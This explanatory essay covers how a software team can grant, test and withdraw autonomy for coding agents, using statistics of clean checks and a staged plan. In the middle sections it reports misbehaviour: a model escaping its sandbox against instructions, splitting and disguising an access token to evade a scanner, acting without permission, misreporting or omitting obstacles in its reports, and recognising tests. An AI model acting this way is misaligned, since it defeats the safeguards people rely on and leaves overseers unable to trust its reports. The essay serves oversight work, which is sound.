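Ruth doesn't want to refuse agents' changes to the tax code forever, so she has to decide what an agent must do before she lets it work more freely, and what would make her withdraw that freedom. Companies usually settle this for human employees through a trial period.

### A contractor's trial and an agent's

A new contractor at the invoicing company might spend his first week reading the code and sitting in on calls without changing anything. Then he gets small tickets, and an engineer reads every line he submits. If those go well, reviewers stop looking closely at his wording fixes. By the third month he may be designing a feature himself.

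A team can put an agent through the same stages. The contractor's quiet week helps him learn the code, but an agent can read the code in minutes, so its first stage is mainly for the team to observe it. The agent works on real tickets or reviews real pull requests, nothing it produces takes effect, and the team compares its results with what people did. Vercel's classifier spent about three weeks in this stage. Next, the agent makes suggestions that a person must accept. Then it works alone on low-risk tasks, and later it gets a wider scope, such as larger tickets or permission to start work when an alert fires.

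Anthropic starts every new reviewing agent in "shadow mode". As Clinton describes it, the agents post comments for a person to approve "until trust is earned". Meanwhile, his team tries to get malicious changes past them. Once agents approve changes themselves, people check a sample of the approvals. Anthropic also has Claude assess the security risk of new projects. Once the security team was confident in those assessments, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough. Clinton doesn't say how long any of this took or what results were good enough.

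A team can test a reviewing agent much faster by planting faults than by waiting for real ones. If one change in 100 has a serious fault, an agent that approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and 300 ordinary changes will contain only about three faults. Planting 30 faults gives the team ten times as many test cases. If the agent catches all 30, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten faults of that kind.

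Old incidents are a good source of faults to plant. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had already escaped the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average. Still, a reviewer that misses about two thirds of the bugs behind a company's incidents shouldn't be its only reviewer.

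### What 300 clean changes prove

If an agent's changes fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that 300 randomly chosen changes contain no failures is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A team that checks 300 such changes and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, dividing three by the number of changes checked gives approximately the same 95% upper limit as the full calculation.

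If the team merges 1,000 agent changes a week and checks 2% of them, it checks 20 a week and takes 15 weeks to reach 300. If it checks 10%, it takes three weeks. Both schedules take about 150 hours in total, at half an hour per change, but the faster one takes 50 hours a week, which is all the review time that ten engineers have.

A failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten faulty changes a week at that volume. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 checks with no failures, which would take nearly three years if it checked 2% of changes.

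Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without a failure. A team that wants to use it will be tempted to restart the count after a failure, but with enough restarts almost any agent will pass. An agent that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 checks in a row without a failure after about 1,940 checks on average. It is better to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. With one failure allowed, the team needs 473 checks for the same confidence.

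All of this assumes that the checks find every fault. If reviewers notice only half of them, 300 clean checks put the true failure rate below 2%, not 1%. The sample must also be random, or the team must correct for how it chose the changes. Anthropic checks a larger share of riskier approvals, which is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate in such a sample would overstate the rate across all approvals.

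An agent's record on one kind of work is also weak evidence about another. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 weekly changes affect tax. A 2% sample includes about one of them a week, so the team would need almost six years to check 300 tax changes. If a person already reads every tax change carefully before approving it, the team gets its 300 checks in six weeks with no extra work. A record on one-hour tickets doesn't show that an agent can work alone for two days either, since coding agents fail more often on longer tasks.

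### A new model before the count is finished

The team may be using a different model before its 15 weeks are up. Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that models that had led its AI capabilities index since GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. A team that checks 20 changes a week would check 140 in that time. If all are clean, the failure rate is probably below 2.1%, a much weaker bound than 1%.

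A team doesn't have to switch whenever another company takes the lead, and Epoch counts even a tiny increase in the score as a new leader. But a team that stayed with one maker would also have had less than 15 weeks between releases. Going by the release dates in Epoch's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 ten weeks after that, and Opus 4.8 six weeks later. If the vendor still offers the old version, the team can finish its trial on that, but it may miss a large improvement. One update to Claude Fable more than doubled its success rate on freelance projects.

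An agent's track record partly reflects the model it was running on, and the next model may behave better or worse. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of a task and to admit what it couldn't do. GPT-6.1 Astra, tested a month earlier, had got worse at both. Customers couldn't have predicted this from the version numbers. After another model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a code fix.

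Some of the old model's record still applies to the new one. If vague tickets caused most of the old model's failures, they will probably cause failures in the new model too, and the tests that caught those failures still work. So the team doesn't have to restart the agent at observation, but it should move the agent back to making suggestions that a person must accept until there is some evidence about the new model itself.

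### Rerunning old tickets

An agent can supply part of that evidence overnight by redoing old tickets. Suppose the team has saved 300 old tickets, each with a copy of the code as it was at the time. If each ticket takes an hour, 50 agents working at once would finish in six hours.

Judging the results takes longer. At half an hour per result, people would again need 150 hours. The team can save most of that time by attaching tests to each ticket, written by people once they knew what could go wrong, and reading only the changes that fail those tests or behave differently from the accepted fix. Agents that review changes are easier to retest because the team already has a list of the faults it planted.

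Rerunning a few hundred old tickets will probably miss rare failures, however. If a model does something disastrous once in 5,000 tasks, 300 reruns have about a 6% chance of including it, but at 1,000 merges a week it would happen about every five weeks. A big company can run far more tasks. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor partly through a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and a one-in-5,000 failure would turn up about 11 times in such a test.

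A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, saw signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's safety report on the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, found more signs of it in that model, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The team can't easily tell whether recognising a test changed how a model behaved. Real tickets probably look more like ordinary work than invented ones do, though a codebase whose latest change is eight months old might still reveal the test. The team should therefore also check the new model's first live changes before it restores any independence.

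### Why OpenAI took a model away from its own staff

OpenAI has withdrawn autonomy from a model that its existing tests hadn't shown to be a problem. In 2026 it gave a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, then paused their access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why.

In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming challenge only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet), then opened the pull request. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined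 them when it needed the token.

OpenAI changed its safeguards as well as the model because a person approving those steps one at a time might have seen nothing wrong. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session so the user can decide whether to continue.

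OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did no harm. A team that reruns its own incidents should grade a near miss like this by what the command would have done if it had finished.

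OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported that it hadn't seen the model get round the safeguards in any serious way. It acknowledges that a rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the model doesn't act the same way every time. A team can allow for this by repeating the rerun. If a fault used to appear in one run out of ten, a team needs 29 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

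### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting its actions to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

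The model had also improved at complex tasks and become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised steps. A team that promotes its agent for finishing more tickets could easily reward unauthorised steps too, so it should count them separately and not let a high completion rate make up for them.

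OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the model. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons for stopping GPT-6.1. Customers can check for these omissions by comparing the agent's summaries with its logs.

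OpenAI has also restarted paused training in steps. On 28 August it resumed a large training run once new safety requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experimental runs. After a separate pause in September, it resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg.

A software team can do the same on a small scale by suspending the agent, finding the cause, making a change and restoring the agent one stage of autonomy lower than before. Suspending an agent is in some ways easier than suspending a contractor, who may lose income and take the decision personally. But the suspension has to cover every copy of the model that does the same kind of work, because they share the fault. A company that has given all such work to one model needs somebody else who can do it that week.

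### A plan for replacing two contractors

Suppose the invoicing company doesn't use agents yet. Its ten engineers submit 80 changes a week and two contractors submit 16. Reviewing all 96 takes 48 of the engineers' 50 review hours. The company wants an agent to take over the contractors' tickets.

Even if someone checks all of those 16 weekly changes, reaching 300 clean checks takes 19 weeks. The company will almost certainly have a new model by then, so it can't prove a failure rate below 1% from its own checks. It can aim to show a rate below 5%, which takes 59 clean checks, or just under four weeks. A 5% limit is acceptable only if a person still approves anything that could do serious damage.

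The company first writes down what counts as a serious fault: a wrong amount on an invoice, lost data, a security hole or work outside the ticket's scope. Clumsy or unfinished work doesn't count, because reviewers can send it back, but the team records how often they do so.

The company also keeps both contractors on full pay for the first two stages. Once the agent takes their tickets, they have time to write down what only they know, such as how the stored dates affect the reminder emails. They also save 60 old tickets for reruns and prepare 30 planted faults for the agent that will review code. The company tells them why it wants this work. One of them then stays on call for three months.

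| Stage | What the agent may do | What the team checks | What it takes to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (four weeks) | Works on copies of the contractors' tickets and can't open pull requests | An engineer compares eight pairs of results a week without knowing who made which | Its work is acceptable at least as often as the contractors', with no step outside a ticket |
| Suggestions (at least four weeks) | Opens pull requests for all 16 tickets a week | An engineer who didn't assign the ticket reviews each change and compares the agent's summary with its log | No serious fault in 59 changes, and the reviewing agent catches all 30 planted faults |
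| Low-risk work alone (at least 12 weeks) | Merges about five low-risk changes a week after automated review | An engineer reads those five within a week of the merge and approves the other 11 beforehand | No serious fault in 59 low-risk merges |
| Wider scope | Takes larger tickets and starts work on alerts | The same checks, with a person approving all the new kinds of work | Nothing further: changes to tax, payments, logs and existing tests always need a person |

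The observation stage fits into the two spare review hours if each comparison takes 15 minutes. The agent's access stays as narrow as its current tasks allow, and a promotion doesn't widen it automatically.

The team may restart the count of 59 once, after finding and fixing the cause of a serious fault. The restart raises the chance of passing from 55% to 80% for an agent with serious faults in 1% of its changes. But it also raises the chance from 5% to about 9% for an agent with serious faults in 5% of its changes. After a second serious fault, the agent goes back to observation.

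The third stage benefits customers, who get a corrected help page the same day. It saves the company almost no review time, since an engineer still reads the five low-risk changes. Sampling one or two of them would save perhaps two hours a week, but it would take most of a year to produce any useful evidence.

Three rules take autonomy away:

1. The team suspends the agent at once after any serious fault, or if its summary claims something that its log contradicts.
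2. The agent drops one stage if the team reverts two or more changes in any batch of 20. If its true revert rate is 2%, this will happen by bad luck in about 6% of batches, or roughly once every five months. If the rate is 10%, it will happen in about 61% of them.
3. The company gives the tickets back to people if reviewing and repairing the agent's work takes more than 12 hours a week for four weeks in a row. Reviewing the contractors' work took eight.

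Some faults appear late, as the tax rounding error did, so the team counts each fault in the week its code was merged and reopens that week's count if necessary.

When the vendor changes the model, the agent goes back to only suggesting changes. It redoes the 60 old tickets overnight, and engineers read the results that differ. They then review its next 20 live changes, which takes a little over a week, before it can merge anything alone again. The third stage lasts 12 weeks, so the 59 low-risk merges may well come from two versions of the model, and they won't prove a 5% limit for either. The fourth stage therefore gives the agent new kinds of work but doesn't remove any approvals.

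Any of the ten engineers can suspend the agent or move it down a stage, and only has to write one line explaining why. Restoring it or moving it up requires approval from both the owner of the affected code (Ruth, if it involves tax) and an engineer who doesn't assign the agent's tickets. The same two people must agree to loosen a rule. They can't do this while the agent is suspended, and the change takes effect after a week. The rules are in a file that no agent's account can change. The manager who saved the contractors' fees can propose a looser rule but can't vote on it.
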